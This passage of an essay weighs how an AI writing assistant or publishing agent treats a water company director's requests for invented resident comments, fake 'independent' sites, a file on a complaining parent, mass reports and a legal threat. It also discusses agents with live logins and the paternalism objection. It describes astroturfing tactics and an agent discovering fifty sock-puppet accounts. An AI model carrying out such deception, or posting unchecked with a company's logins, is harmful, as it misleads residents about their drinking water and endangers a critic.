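- Has that person read it and agreed to it?
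- Who is paying, and where will readers see that?
- Which record supports this claim?

An assistant that asked all four questions about every draft would be tiresome. A press officer who wants a statement for her director to sign has already answered most of them. The questions become important when a text speaks for someone other than the client, is written in many voices, or urges an official to make a decision. Even then, it is often enough to ask "Whose name should I put at the bottom?", which is a normal part of drafting.

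OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec allows for such questions. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should check when a person might not endorse the request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative if needed.

The director could be lying when he says that twenty customers have agreed to sign, but the assistant usually has no way to contact them, and it can reasonably go ahead. It should not ignore evidence that he is lying, though. If he then asks it to make up the customers' names, jobs and children, it should conclude that the customers don't exist.

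### Invented neighbours and invented experts

The assistant can refuse the persona request without asking questions, because the director has already described the deception. He wants fifty invented residents, each with a name, a job and a comment praising the water, to post in local Facebook groups. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) supports firm rules where their absence would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation". A firm rule fits here because clients would soon learn which excuses work if the assistant weighed every request for fake residents on its merits.

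The assistant could reply:

> I can't write comments from invented residents, because people would take them for real neighbours. I can help you find out what your customers think and publish that. You could send this to everyone who has contacted you this month: "May we quote you about your tap water? We will use your own words, with or without your name, and say that we asked you. We want to hear complaints as well as praise." If you send me the answers, I'll choose a selection that keeps their balance of praise and criticism. I can also write a short post about the test results for the company's own account today.

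The assistant refuses in one sentence and gives the director something he can use that afternoon, though it may not be what he hoped for. If forty of fifty customers complain, a fair selection will be mostly complaints, and he may prefer to publish nothing.

He might say that he only wants the comments for staff training. The assistant can write practice material, but staff need practice with angry or confused customers, and fifty cheerful comments would teach them very little. His request for ready-to-post praise doesn't fit that explanation.

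The director wants three "independent" websites, supposedly run by a parents' group, a retired chemist and a consumer magazine. These are the same deception, aimed partly at chatbots. The assistant should refuse to build the sites or write their articles, but it can put the company's readings in a plain table, with dates and methods, on the company's own site. If the director wants independent confirmation, he can pay a real laboratory to test the water, provided the laboratory publishes the results under its own name, says who paid, and is free to report a bad reading.

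### The parent who noticed the delay

The director next asks for a file on the parent who first complained about the late results, saying he needs it because she is coming to a meeting. The assistant can prepare him using the letters she sent to the company, listing each complaint with the evidence and a proposed answer. It should not search her other posts or find out where she works, because he doesn't need that information to answer her and could use much of it to frighten her.

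If she also leads a campaign group, the company may ask for a critique of the group's published report, because publishing a report invites replies. Her family and her private posts remain off limits. If someone sends the company a threat of violence, an employee should keep the message and give it to the police, whoever wrote it.

The director also wants to report all the parent's posts to the platform. Most of them are accurate, and being unpleasant to the company doesn't break any rule. If one post includes an engineer's home address, the assistant can help an employee report that post and explain which rule it breaks. It should not help report the others, even if the director argues that the platform will sort out the good reports from the bad, because a mistake by the platform would lose the parent her account without any loss to the company.

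Finally, he wants a lawyer's letter threatening to sue her unless she deletes her posts about the delay. He has already told the assistant that the results were late, which confirms her complaint. The assistant should refuse, even if he calls the letter a bluff, because the threat alone may silence her.

If she had instead published something false, such as an invented lead reading of 80 micrograms, the assistant could write to ask for a correction and enclose the real result. If the company still wanted to consider legal action, the assistant could organise the evidence for its lawyer, including any that weakened the case. Many posts will mix false and true claims, such as "They poisoned my kids and published the results late." The company should answer the poisoning claim with its readings and admit that it published them late.

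The Model Spec's advice on rash messages helps only partly here. Mowshowitz quotes its example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Warning the user and leaving the choice to them works well for a sarcastic press release, which will mostly embarrass the company, but poorly for a baseless threat, which will mostly harm the parent, who has no say in the conversation.

### When the assistant publishes by itself

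An agent with the company's logins can do more harm than an assistant that only drafts, because it can post replies that nobody at the company has checked. If it posts 300 replies a day and 1% contain a wrong figure, it will give three people a day false information about their drinking water.

An agent may also learn the purpose of the comments it has written, for example by opening a password file and finding logins for fifty residents' accounts. It should then stop, even if each comment seemed harmless at the time. Anthropic prohibits agents from managing multiple accounts to evade detection.

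The director may say that the accounts are part of a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Model Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. An agent with live logins to a public platform has good reason to be careful, because the parents reading its posts don't know about any test.

With a few limits, an agent can still do much of the work:

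| Task | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Count claims and prepare a daily summary without names | Any search for an individual |
| Answering | Reply once from the official account, using approved answers, to people who address the company | Reports of illness, threats, and questions with no approved answer |
| Publishing | Correct a typing error on the company's page | New claims, apologies and anything under another person's name |
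| Reporting accounts | Collect evidence that accounts are fake | Sending the report |

Its replies should also say that an AI wrote them. Anthropic requires this of agents that communicate directly with the public, and makes users responsible for what their agents do.

The most important limit applies when new information arrives. Suppose the company approves the answer "All our readings are below the legal limit" on Monday, and a laboratory finds a high reading on Wednesday. If the agent keeps posting Monday's answer, it will reassure people whose water may be unsafe. The agent should check the latest results before each batch of replies and stop if any reading is missing or over the legal limit. A person then has to decide quickly what to tell the public.

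An agent also has to get answers about names and payment before it starts. Once it has sent two hundred letters, it is too late to ask whether the residents agreed. If the agent can't reach the director, it can save the drafts and carry on with the daily summary.

### Three objections

The director may object that he will lose if he can't use fake accounts, because somebody is already using them against his company. The California vote gives this objection some support. People inside the agency thought the flood of messages had almost certainly influenced the board, which normally received only a handful of comments on an item. But the board faced other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a lawsuit.

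Suppose 300 real residents write to the council in favour of stricter water tests and 100 write against them, so 75% of the letters are in favour. If the opponents add 20,000 fake letters, that share falls to about 1.5%. If the supporters respond with 20,000 fake letters of their own, the share rises to just over 50%. Retaliating helps the supporters, but the council still can't see that three out of four residents who wrote favoured stricter tests. The supporters would do better to persuade the council to contact a sample of the senders, or to bring some of the 300 to a meeting.

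That may not be enough. The regulator in California contacted some senders, but the vote still went ahead. An honest organisation will sometimes lose to a dishonest one, and a client whose assistant refuses to create personas has to accept that risk. The risk seems worth taking for the water company. Experiments have found that openly presented facts can change minds, and most of the covert campaigns that investigators have exposed attracted few readers. The company also needs parents to believe its test results, and they would have reason to doubt those results if they discovered that it had invented fifty neighbours.

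Another objection is that refusing achieves nothing, since the director can use a different tool. Sometimes he will. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT declined to plan it, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a developer watching. Refusals therefore do little to protect the public, and platforms still have to find the accounts running these campaigns.

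Some clients are less determined than a state propaganda unit. A press officer in a hurry who asks for "some comments from happy customers" may not have thought about whether the customers exist. If the assistant offers her a message asking real customers for comments, she may well use it. This is a good reason to offer an alternative with every refusal, and to make the alternative quicker than finding another tool. No one seems to have measured how many clients accept such offers.

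The objection would also excuse acts that are clearly wrong. If an accountant refuses to falsify a tax return, her client may find someone less scrupulous, but that doesn't make it acceptable for her to do it. If every developer reasoned that a competitor would do the work anyway, clients could easily find help with any deception.

The most serious objection is that assistants should not police lawful speech. Much hidden persuasion is legal, especially in politics, and a few companies supply the assistants that millions of people write with. If those assistants refuse whatever their developers find distasteful, these companies will decide what ordinary people can easily say. Developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic, for example, dropped its blanket ban on campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" when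 it substitutes its own judgement for people's.

The objection is right in many cases. The assistant should help the company publish a one-sided article against stricter tests, call a campaign group reckless, or mock a hostile columnist, as long as the company signs the work and the factual claims are true. It should help the group reply in the same tone. It should also help an engineer write an unsigned pamphlet about the company's failures if she could lose her job for signing it. If the assistant softened all of these into polite, balanced prose, it would be imposing its own taste on a public argument.

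The refusals in the water company's case are much narrower. The assistant declines to invent speakers, hide who is paying, or frighten someone into silence, but the director can still make any argument under the company's name. Refusing the mass reports and the legal threat also protects lawful speech, since both were meant to remove a parent's accurate posts. The paid article is the hardest to judge, because in some places the professor could legally publish it without mentioning the company. Even in that case, the assistant objects only to the concealment. It will still help with every argument in the article, and the director can delete the line about the payment himself.
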